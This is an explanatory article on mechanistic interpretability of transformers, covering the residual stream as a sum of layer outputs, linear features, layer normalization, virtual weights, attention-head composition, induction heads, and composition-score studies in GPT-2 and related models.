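# The residual stream and linear features in transformer models

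## What are the residual stream and a linear feature?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most large language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. For each token position, it keeps one vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. This list has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer uses the current vector to compute another and adds the two together. The running total is called the residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

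Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, want to know what those numbers represent. They call a property of the input that the model represents a feature, such as the text being in French. Many think that a model represents such a property as a direction in the space of these vectors, so that one can measure the property by how far the vector points in that direction. A feature represented this way is called a linear feature. Engineers build the adding-up into the network, but researchers have to find out by experiment whether the features are linear.

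### One token through the network

GPT-3 and many later language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. As an example, we will split the text "The river bank" into three tokens and follow the last one, "bank", through such a model.

The model first looks up the vector for "bank" in an embedding matrix, which holds one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. In the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), these vectors had 512 entries, and the model added a second vector that encoded the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the stream, $x_0$.

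Next comes an attention layer, which consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head uses learned matrices to compute a query from the vector at "bank", and a key and a value from the vector at each position. A softmax turns the dot products of the query with the keys into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values using these weights, then multiplies the average by an output matrix to get a vector of the stream's full length. The head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, where $A_{ij}$ is the weight on position $j$. A mask sets the weights of later positions to zero, so a head at "bank" can use information from "river", but not the other way around. Vaswani and colleagues described the layer as stacking the heads' results and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head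 its own output matrix and summing the results, so each head can be treated as a separate component.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called the feed-forward layer or FFN, computes $W_2 \max(0, W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$ in the original design, which has 2048 neurons per layer. Each neuron takes the dot product of the stream vector with its input weights, adds a constant, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and multiplies its output vector by that number. In their teaching notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe the input weights as pattern detectors. The MLP layer runs on each token position separately with the same weights, so each position has its own stream, and only attention moves information between positions.

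After each of these layers comes an addition. Write $x_l$ for the stream at one position after $l$ additions, and $f_l$ for the next layer, whether attention or MLP:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

(An attention layer also takes the streams at earlier positions as input, which the notation leaves out.) Substituting the equation into itself, layer after layer, gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l).$$

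He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, derived this sum for image-recognition networks and contrasted it with a plain network. In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input, so the final vector is roughly a long product of matrices applied to $x_0$. In the sum, the embedding of "bank" is still a term at the last layer. According to Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, most current language models run the MLP layer after the attention layer, while in Google's PaLM both layers take the same vector as input. Both arrangements give a sum.

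After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces a logit for each token in the vocabulary by taking a dot product with the stream, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because matrix multiplication distributes over addition, the logits also split into one contribution per component, as Loftus and colleagues note, if we ignore the normalization discussed below. One contribution comes directly from the embedding, so it can depend only on the current token. Elhage and colleagues found that it often helps predict pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama".

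### Reading a direction

A direction is a vector of length one, which means its squared entries add up to one. Suppose, in a made-up four-dimensional example, that the direction $d = (0,\ 0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$ stands for "this passage is about water". The dot product of the stream with $d$, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, measures how much of the stream lies along $d$.

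| Step at "bank" | Vector added | Stream afterwards | Dot product with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0, 1, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Attention layer | (0, 3, 0, 4) | (2, 3, 1, 4) | 5 |
| MLP layer | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (3, 3, 0, 4) | 5 |

The embedding gives a reading of zero because "bank" alone could just as well mean a financial bank. The attention layer then moves information from "river" and adds $5d$, which raises the reading to 5. Next, the MLP layer adds a vector orthogonal (at right angles) to $d$. Its dot product with $d$ is zero, so the reading stays at 5 even though two of the four entries in the residual stream have changed.

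The reading of a sum is the sum of the readings, here 0 + 5 + 0. The separate writes show that the attention layer added the water feature, but the final vector alone does not. If the MLP layer had written (1, 1, −1, 0), the reading would be 5.6, and we couldn't tell from that number alone that the extra 0.6 came from an accidental overlap between directions.

Components usually read and write several directions at once. The linear combinations of $d$ and a second direction form a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of the four-dimensional stream. Each head in the original transformer worked internally with vectors of 64 numbers, so everything it could write to the 512-dimensional stream lay in a subspace of at most 64 dimensions.

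### What layer normalization does to a read

In current designs a component does not receive the stream vector quite as it stands, because layer normalization comes first. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, give the formula

$$\mathrm{LN}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and the standard deviation of the entries of $v$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned scales and offsets. The operation centres the vector and then rescales it to a standard size.

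The stream at "bank" ended as (3, 3, 0, 4), with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.5. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the next component receives about (0.33, 0.33, −1.67, 1), and its reading along $d$ is 1. If a later layer adds (6, 0, −6, 0), which is orthogonal to $d$, the dot product of the raw stream with $d$ is still 5. But the standard deviation rises to 5.4, so the reading after normalization drops to 0.28. The attention layer's write is still in the stream unchanged, but it makes up a smaller share of what later components receive.

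Elhage and colleagues mostly set normalization aside because everything in it except the scale factor is a fixed operation that can be merged into the component's input matrix. This is reasonable for working out which directions a component reads, but how strongly it reads them depends, through the scale factor, on everything else in the stream.

The rescaling changes the copy that enters the component and leaves the stream itself unchanged. This arrangement is called pre-norm, and it is the current standard according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025). It needs one extra normalization before the unembedding because the accumulated sum usually has a high variance by then, as *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (2023) explains.

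The original 2017 transformer normalized after each addition, so the new stream was $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$ and every layer rescaled everything that earlier layers had written. Strictly, then, it has no residual stream in the sense of the sum above. The design changed because these post-norm models were hard to train. Xiong and colleagues showed that they start out with large gradients near the output, which makes training unstable unless the learning rate begins very small and rises slowly. Without this warm-up, a German-to-English model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of 8.45, compared with about 34 with it. The study's pre-norm models trained well without warm-up.

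The plain sum does not hold for Leela, a post-norm chess-playing network that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines. A newer variant, Peri-LN, normalizes each component's output as well as its input. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes it as a response to a weakness of pre-norm, under which the stream vectors can grow exponentially from layer to layer. Peri-LN rescales each component's output before adding it to the stream and does not rescale the total, so the stream is still a plain sum of what the components add.

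### From memory cells to the residual stream

Neural networks were carrying values forward unchanged two decades before the transformer. In ordinary recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, the learning signal decays as it travels back through the steps. The LSTM, a recurrent network introduced in *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997), had special units through which the signal passed without decay, and could learn connections across more than 1000 steps. Each unit carries its state forward through a connection to itself, which *A Survey of Recursive and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) likens to a skip connection of weight 1 from a layer's input to its output.

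In May 2015 Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, moved the idea from time to depth. A highway layer computes

$$y = H(x)\cdot T(x) + x\cdot(1-T(x)),$$

where $H$ is an ordinary layer and $T$ is a learned gate with values between zero and one. Where the gate is near zero, the input passes through almost unaltered. The three started training with the gates nearly shut, so that each layer at first did little more than hand on its input, and they gave the name "information highways" to the paths that result. In their trained networks of 50 layers, most outputs stayed constant over many layers.

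ResNets followed in December. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a plain 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one on the ImageNet photographs (28.54 against 27.94 percent error), and had higher error on the training images too. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one, with the extra layers doing nothing, but training did not find that solution. He and colleagues dropped the gates and used $y = F(x) + x$, where doing nothing only requires $F$ to be zero. The error of the 34-layer network fell to 25.03 percent. $F$ has to learn the difference between the desired output and the input, which is the "residual" in the name.

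The first ResNets applied a nonlinear function after each addition. According to the 2016 paper by He and colleagues, the plain sum holds exactly when the shortcut passes its input on unchanged and nothing acts on the total after the addition. Pre-norm transformers meet both conditions, but post-norm transformers fail the second. The paper also tested networks that break the first condition. In a 110-layer network with 54 shortcuts, halving both the shortcut and the layer's output at every step raised the error on a standard image test from 6.61 to 12.35 percent. Halving the shortcut alone made training fail. Credit for residual learning is disputed. Schmidhuber (2025) has published a timeline in *Who invented deep residual learning?*, though he co-authored the LSTM and highway papers and so has a stake in the dispute.

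Transformers took the residual connection from ResNets, and for some years people often called the vectors it carries embeddings. Elhage and colleagues preferred "residual stream", partly because "embedding" suggests a vector about the token at its own position, whereas the stream often holds information about other tokens. The older word "highway" fits in that a write stays in the sum at every later layer by default, without any component having to maintain it. To remove the water feature from "bank", some component would have to write (0, −3, 0, −4). Unlike a highway network, a transformer has no gate that can close the shortcut.

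### A fact and a hypothesis

Anyone can confirm from the code alone that the residual stream of a pre-norm transformer is a sum. This is true even before training, when the weights are random and no direction represents anything. The linearity of features is a claim about what the model learns in training, and it could be false even though the stream is exactly a sum.

The transformer architecture allows features that a later layer can use even though they have no direction of their own. Suppose a model marks a property with two entries of its residual stream, $a$ and $b$, which have the same sign when the property is present, as in (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs when it is absent, as in (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No direction separates the two groups, because the readings of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) along any direction are negatives of each other, and so are the readings of (1, −1) and (−1,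 1). Two MLP neurons can still recover the property if one computes $\max(0, a+b)$ and the other $\max(0, -a-b)$, since their outputs add up to 2 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent.

Apart from normalization, every component begins with a linear map, so a single dot product can recover a property that lies along a direction. The hypothesis that models represent properties as directions is therefore attractive, but this doesn't show that training produces such representations.

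The two claims are easy to confuse because papers often mention a direction in passing. For example, Liang and colleagues illustrate their survey with a mathematics question that they gave to a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model's sampled answers agreed with one another but were wrong, and the stream vector lay near what they call the uncertain direction. The stream vector exists by construction, but only measurements on the trained model can establish that one direction tracks uncertainty, on this question and on others.

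## How does one layer send information to a later one?

Layers in a transformer communicate only through the residual stream. An earlier layer adds a vector to the stream, and a later layer multiplies the stream by its input weights. The information that passes between them depends on the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights, which we can multiply together without running the model on any text. Elhage and colleagues built their framework on this calculation. They used small models with attention layers but no MLP layers, and set aside biases and normalization. For ordinary language models, the calculation needs some corrections, which we give at the end of this section.

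### Heads write separately

We can treat the heads of an attention layer as separate components because the layer's output matrix splits into blocks of columns, one block per head. If $r^1, r^2, \dots$ are the heads' result vectors, multiplying the stacked results by the matrix gives a sum:

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 & \cdots \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \cdots$$

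Each block of the output matrix multiplies only its own head's result. No term mixes two heads, so deleting one head's term leaves the layer's other terms unchanged. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one large multiplication runs faster than many small ones.

Interpretability researchers often use GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. According to *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, its residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each attention layer has 12 heads that work internally with vectors of 64 numbers.

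### Where a head attends and what it copies

In the formula for a head's output, $\sum_j A_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, the matrices $W_O$ and $W_V$ occur only as a product, which we can call $W_{OV}$. The same thing happens inside the attention weights. Before the softmax, the score of position $j$ is the dot product of a query and a key (models also divide it by a constant, which we leave out):

$$(W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

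So a head consists of two separate calculations. The QK circuit, given by $W_{QK}$, determines which positions the head attends to. The OV circuit, given by $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from those positions and the directions it writes the copy in. Both matrices are 768 by 768 in GPT-2 Small, but each is a product of two thin matrices, so neither can use more than 64 dimensions of the stream.

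Queries, keys and values are only intermediate steps. If we doubled every entry of $W_V$ and halved every entry of $W_O$, the values would double but the head would behave exactly as before. This is why Elhage and colleagues study products of the weight matrices, such as $W_O W_V$.

In the earlier example, "The river bank", the stream at "bank" helps determine how much weight the head puts on "river". The vector that the head copies depends only on the stream at "river" and on $W_{OV}$, so any other position where the head puts the same weight on "river" receives the same vector from it.

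Researchers still describe heads this way. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) explains one mechanism with terms borrowed from computer memory. The stream at the current token contains a pointer, and the stream at an earlier token contains an address and some content, called the payload. The QK circuit matches the pointer to the address, and the OV circuit copies the payload.

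### A neuron reads one direction and writes another

An MLP layer is also a sum of separate writes. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_u g(w_{\text{in},u} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out},u}$$

where $u$ runs over the neurons, $w_{\text{in},u}$ and $w_{\text{out},u}$ are a neuron's input and output vectors, and $g$ is the nonlinear function, such as $\max(0, \cdot)$, that turns its reading into an activation. Training sets the two vectors independently, so a neuron can respond to one direction and write along a completely different one.

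A neuron always writes along the same direction, but what it reads includes a contribution from every vector in the stream that isn't orthogonal to its input vector, no matter which component wrote that vector.

### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier MLP layer has activations $a$, one number per neuron. It adds $W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}\, a$ to the stream, where the columns of the matrix are the neurons' output vectors. A later MLP layer begins by multiplying the stream by $W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}$, whose rows are its neurons' input vectors. If we split the stream into what the earlier layer wrote and everything else, we get

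$$W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\, x = \left(W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}} W_{\text{out}}^{\text{earlier}}\right) a + W_{\text{in}}^{\text{later}}\, x_{\text{rest}}$$

The product in brackets acts like a matrix of direct connections from the earlier neurons to the later ones. Elhage and colleagues call its entries virtual weights, because the model does not store them. Each entry is the dot product of one neuron's output vector with another neuron's input vector. GPT-2 Small has 3072 neurons per layer, so every pair of MLP layers has about 9.4 million virtual weights. The formula is the same however far apart the two layers are, because the layers between them add to the stream without changing the earlier term.

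For example, if one neuron writes along $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$ and a later neuron reads along $(0,\ 1,\ 0)$, the virtual weight between them is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 0.8$. When the earlier neuron has an activation of 5, it adds $(3,\ 4,\ 0)$ to the stream, which raises the later neuron's reading by 4.

| Direction the later neuron reads | Virtual weight | Change in its reading |
|---|---|---|
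| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 | 4 |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| (−0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 0, 0) | −0.6 | −3 |

In the fourth row, the reader is orthogonal to the writer, so the later neuron receives none of the message. The vector $(3,\ 4,\ 0)$ is still in the stream, and any component whose reading direction isn't orthogonal to it can pick it up. If we turn the reader further, the earlier neuron lowers the later one's reading. Rotating both vectors together would leave all these readings unchanged, so the calculation doesn't depend on the stream's coordinate axes. A later section covers whether trained models treat all directions alike.

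The same multiplication works for any component that writes to the residual stream and any later component that reads from it. Multiplying $W_{\text{in}}$ by the embedding matrix $W_E$ shows which tokens directly excite a neuron, and $W_U W_{\text{out}}$ shows which logits the neuron raises. A neuron at one position can also affect a neuron at a later position through an attention head between them. The connection is $w_{\text{in}}^\top W_{OV}\, w_{\text{out}}$, multiplied by the attention weight.

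An untrained model also has virtual weights, and they are rarely exactly zero because random vectors are rarely exactly orthogonal. A nonzero virtual weight is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the connection.

### The paths through a one-layer model

With virtual weights we can rewrite a whole small model as a sum of routes from input tokens to output logits. Take a model with one attention layer and no MLP layer. Let $t_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the entry for the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, so that $W_E t_i$ is the embedding of that token. The logits at position $i$ are

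$$W_U\Big(W_E t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij} W^h_{OV} W_E t_j\Big) = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_j A^h_{ij}\, \big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\, t_j$$

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. A model with 12 heads has 13 kinds of path, one through each head and one that bypasses them all. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the same sum to study how small models fill in the name of a recipient.

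The direct path, $W_U W_E$, bypasses the heads and is all that a model without any layers would have. Such a model sees only the current token, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. In larger models the heads also predict some of these pairs, and the direct path predicts the rest. Despite its name, the unembedding should not undo the embedding, because the direct path would then predict that every token repeats itself.

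Each head contributes a matrix $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, which lists how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. A second matrix of the same size, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one. Together, the two matrices describe patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, a head can raise the probability of "mind" after "in" when "keep" appeared earlier.

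The split between the two circuits also causes a characteristic error. The QK circuit relates "keep" to the current token ("in" or "at"), and the OV circuit relates "keep" to the predicted token ("mind" or "bay"), but neither relates all three. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors when they read the matrices of trained models.

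Most of the heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model copied tokens. One kind of head attended from the fragment "R" back to the whole word " Ralph" and predicted "alph". They counted the copying heads by computing the eigenvalues of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ for each head. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied to a significant degree. However, a head can lower the logits of some tokens it attends to even if all its eigenvalues are positive.

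### Three ways for heads to combine

A second attention layer can read what the heads in the first layer wrote. With 12 heads in each layer, the path expansion has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 paths through one head in each layer. Heads can combine in other ways because each head reads the stream separately for its queries, keys and values. The examples in the table follow the *Explainer & Glossary* and use the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in".

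| Name | Virtual weights | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | $W_Q^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | The stream at "in" contains "expect a location next", which affects where the later head attends from "in" |
| K-composition | $W_K^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | The stream at "Tower" contains "last token of a proper noun", which makes later tokens attend to it |
| V-composition | $W_V^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | The stream at "Tower" contains "is in Paris", and the later head copies this to "in" |

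V-composition joins two heads into what Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. If one head attends to the subject of a clause and another to the previous clause, the pair can attend to the subject of the previous clause. Q- and K-composition do not form a combined head, because they change where the later head attends.

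Elhage and colleagues measured composition in a two-layer model by comparing the size of these matrix products with the sizes of the matrices in them. Unrelated matrices overlap a little by chance, so they subtracted the value expected for random ones. Their published diagram showed almost no composition except K-composition with a single first-layer head. They later found a bug in the software used to make it. The corrected diagram still showed that connection but had more composition overall, including two second-layer heads that also read from a head attending to the last several tokens.

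"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tested virtual attention heads separately by removing all paths through the OV circuits of two heads while keeping the attention patterns fixed. This made little difference to the model's predictions. The paper speculates that virtual heads matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

### The induction head, step by step

The second-layer heads that used K-composition were induction heads, a term coined by Elhage and colleagues. An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. After "A B … A", it predicts "B", whatever the tokens A and B are. For example, if "James Bond" appeared earlier, the head raises the logit of "Bond" the next time "James" appears.

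A single head cannot easily do this. At the second A, the head's query could match the key of the first A, but the head would then copy A. It needs to attend to B, the token after the match, but B's embedding contains nothing about A. An earlier head has to add that information at B's position.

| Component | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Each token | "This token is A" at both A's, "this token is B" at B |
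| Previous-token head in layer 1, at B | "This token is A" from the first A | "The previous token was A" at B |
| QK circuit of the induction head in layer 2 | "This token is A" at the second A (query), "the previous token was A" at B (key) | Nothing, but the match puts a high attention weight on B |
| OV circuit of the induction head | "This token is B" from B | A vector at the second A that points towards the logit of B |
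| Unembedding, at the second A | That vector | A high logit for B |

In symbols, let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the embeddings. If the previous-token head puts all its weight on the first A, and we ignore the other heads, the stream at B after layer 1 is $e_B + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_A$. The induction head at the second A then gives B the score

$$e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, e_B \;+\; e_A^\top W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_A$$

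The right-hand term is the K-composition. For the head to work on any token, this term must be large whenever the same token is on both sides, and the OV circuit must copy the attended token. If the token hasn't occurred before, no key matches, so the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and writes almost nothing.

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) points out that the K-composition term is one of many in the expansion, so researchers have to show that it dominates. With 12 heads in the first layer, the streams behind the query and the key are each a sum of 13 vectors, so the score has 169 terms. Elhage and colleagues found that the term's eigenvalues were extremely biased towards positive values in the induction heads, as matching requires. A large product need not have positive eigenvalues, so this test is not circular, even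 though they had chosen these heads for their large K-composition.

They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence of the current token, even though ordinary word statistics are useless on such text. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on GPT-2 Small, using a random sequence repeated twice. A head in layer 5 attended mostly to the beginning of the text during the first pass, then mostly to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence during the second.

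Ji-An and colleagues describe a second mechanism that produces the same behaviour through Q-composition, so attention patterns alone do not show how a head finds its target. A duplicate-token head at the second A attends to the first A and copies its position, such as "position 7", into the stream. The induction head uses this position as its query, matches it to the key at position 8, and copies B from there. This works only if the stream contains position vectors. Elhage and colleagues added position information only when computing queries and keys, and the popular rotary method also keeps it out of the stream, so models built either way cannot use this mechanism as described.

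### How much the stream has to carry

Information written to the stream stays there until some component cancels it, so Elhage and colleagues compare the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth. An MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons per dimension have written to the stream, and about 100 more per dimension have yet to read from it. Even in the much shallower GPT-2 Small, 18,432 neurons have written to 768 dimensions by the midpoint, or 24 per dimension. Attention heads also write to the stream, and twelve heads that each wrote to their own 64 dimensions would fill all 768 in a single layer.

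The token embeddings leave most of this space free. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices of their larger models were both concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions. They also saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by erasing information written earlier, which the next section discusses.

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually orthogonal directions, so if more than 768 neurons each write along their own direction, a later neuron that reads one neuron's output also picks up a little of others. The interference is somewhat smaller than the number of neurons suggests, because a neuron with an activation of zero writes nothing. A later section explains how models fit more features into the stream than it has dimensions.

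### What virtual weights leave out

Virtual weights give the direct effect of one component on a later component's input. They leave out indirect effects, in which a third component reads what the first one wrote and writes something to the stream as a result. They also don't show how much the later component's output changes. In the example above, the later neuron's input went up by 4. If the rest of the stream contributes −6, the total is −2, and a neuron that computes $\max(0, \cdot)$ outputs zero with or without the added 4. If the rest contributes 1, the neuron's output rises from 1 to 5.

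This matters a great deal because MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues called their lack of progress on these layers a major weakness of their work. They also noted that many attention heads interact with MLP layers, so their method explains less than the remaining third of the parameters.

Attention weights are nonlinear as well. Elhage and colleagues handle this by running the model once to record the attention patterns, then running it again with the patterns fixed. The logits of an attention-only model are then an exactly linear function of the tokens. However, this method misses any effect a change would have had on where the heads attend.

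Layer normalization adds error to estimates of a component's direct effect even at the last step, between the component's write and the logits. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. The usual shortcut multiplies a head's output by the unembedding and keeps the old scale factor. They computed the true direct effect by subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recomputing the normalization and the logits. On average, the two differed by 49 percent of the size of the true effect (95 percent confidence interval, 30 to 66 percent).

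Baroni and colleagues then replaced the changing scale factor with a constant, one normalization layer at a time, and retrained the model briefly after each replacement. The error fell to zero, as the algebra requires, and the model predicted text only slightly worse. A model with the same extra training that kept its normalization still had an error of 58 percent. Attribution patching is a quicker, approximate way to estimate the effects of swapping one activation for another, including indirect effects. Removing normalization left its errors about the same, so they probably come from the other nonlinear parts of the model.

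Each component affects almost every later one through the scale factor, even when the virtual weight between them is zero. The effect is often small. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) reports that, in models trained to add numbers, changing vector lengths by around 10 percent made circuits collapse 1 percent of the time.

Some neurons, however, seem to work mainly through the scale factor. Baroni and colleagues studied three neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium that have large weights and shift all the logits by about the same amount. An equal shift doesn't change the probabilities after the softmax, so judging by their virtual weights, these neurons do almost nothing. But when they replaced the neurons' activations with their averages, the model's predictions got worse, while the same replacement made no difference in the version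 without normalization.

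## Which components of trained models communicate, and over which directions?

Nonzero virtual weights are weak evidence that two components communicate, so researchers ask whether a connection is stronger than chance would produce. The usual measure is the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues applied to their two-layer model. For a writer with output matrix $W$ and a later reader with input matrix $R$, it is

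$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert W\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The division means that doubling all of a component's weights leaves its scores unchanged.

### What the score measures

For two neurons, $W$ and $R$ are single vectors, and the score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. A score of 0.6 can therefore mean that each unit written raises the reading neuron's input by 0.6 or lowers it by 0.6.

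A head reads and writes many directions at different strengths. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, shows that for any two matrices

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,l} p_k\, q_l \cos^2\theta_{kl},$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight on its $k$-th input direction, $q_l$ is the share of the writer's on its $l$-th output direction, and $\theta_{kl}$ is the angle between the two. So $C^2$ is a weighted average of squared cosines. A random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, so turning one of the two components at random gives an expected $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$. In GPT-2 Small this is 1/768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

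A high score means the writer writes most strongly along the directions the reader reads most strongly. A score of zero means the two are orthogonal and the reader receives nothing. The score expected by chance lies between these, so a pair at chance still transmits some signal. For example, a reader with 64 random dimensions receives about a twelfth of the squared length of whatever any component writes.

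The score also does not measure how much information a channel can carry. Two heads that use the same 64 dimensions, all at equal strength, have $C^2 = 64 \times (1/64)^2 = 1/64$, or a $C$ of 0.125, while two heads that share one direction and use no others score 1, even though they share fewer dimensions.

### Narrow channels in a known circuit

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) tested the score on heads of GPT-2 Small that earlier work had shown to interact. The model has to complete "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is a mover head, which copies a name to the output. Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 lower head 9.9's attention to "John". The inhibition heads rely on head 3.0, a duplicate-token head, which marks names that have occurred before.

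The plain composition score did not find these connections. Pairs known to interact did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites it as a sum of parts:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads along one direction and writes along another, with strength $s_i$. Scoring the parts separately gave much clearer results for two of the three kinds of composition.

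| Connection | Kind | Parts that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibition head 8.6 to mover head 9.9 | Query | One, 5 standard deviations above the head's average |
| Duplicate-token head 3.0 to inhibition head 7.9 | Value | Two |
| Previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 | Key | None |

The key channel may need more directions. An inhibition head only has to pass on which of two names to avoid, whereas a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens it saw. Wang's results fit this explanation. When Wang scores whole matrices, head 4.11 has the highest key-composition score with each of the model's five main induction heads, so the connection is visible in the weights even though no single direction accounts for it.

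To find out whether the model uses the narrow channels, Merullo and colleagues edited the weights and measured the mover head's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the one part of an inhibition head that stood out usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14 percent, though for head 7.3 it had little effect. They also tried keeping only one part of each inhibition head and deleting the rest. The difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the parts that compose best with the mover head, and to 0.04 when they kept each head's strongest part. So the inhibition heads do not write most strongly along the direction that matters most for the mover head's attention.

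A further experiment showed that the direction encodes a position in a list rather than a particular name. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of its outstanding direction, chosen without regard to the text. Depending on the sign of the multiple, the mover head attended less to the first or the second name in the sentence, whichever names they were. When they swapped the inhibition signal between pairs of nearly identical sentences, the model lost 97.5 percent of its logit preference for the right name, and its prediction switched to the other name in 35 percent of cases.

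The same channel limits the model on longer lists. Merullo and colleagues gave it a list of objects, followed by the same list in a new order with one object missing, and asked for the missing one. Three inhibition directions span a space in which different regions make the mover head attend to different items. With about nine or ten items, the regions become small and start to break up. Moving the stream into the region for the missing object raised accuracy from 64 to 86 percent with three objects, and to about 51 percent with eight, which is roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. This shows that the channel controls which item the model retrieves. The experimenters had to know the answer to choose the region, so the model did not become better at working out which object was missing.

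### A census of every connection

Merullo and colleagues started from heads whose behaviour was already known, while Wang scored every possible connection in seven models. These were three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M, and three sizes of Pythia, with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Wang included heads, MLP neurons, and the embedding and unembedding matrices. For each pair of heads, Wang computed how far $C^2$ lay from $1/d$, in units of the standard deviation that random rotations would produce.

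In trained models, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, averaged over the three kinds of composition. In randomly initialized models, only 2 to 3 percent were that far above chance, and another 2 to 3 percent were that far below.

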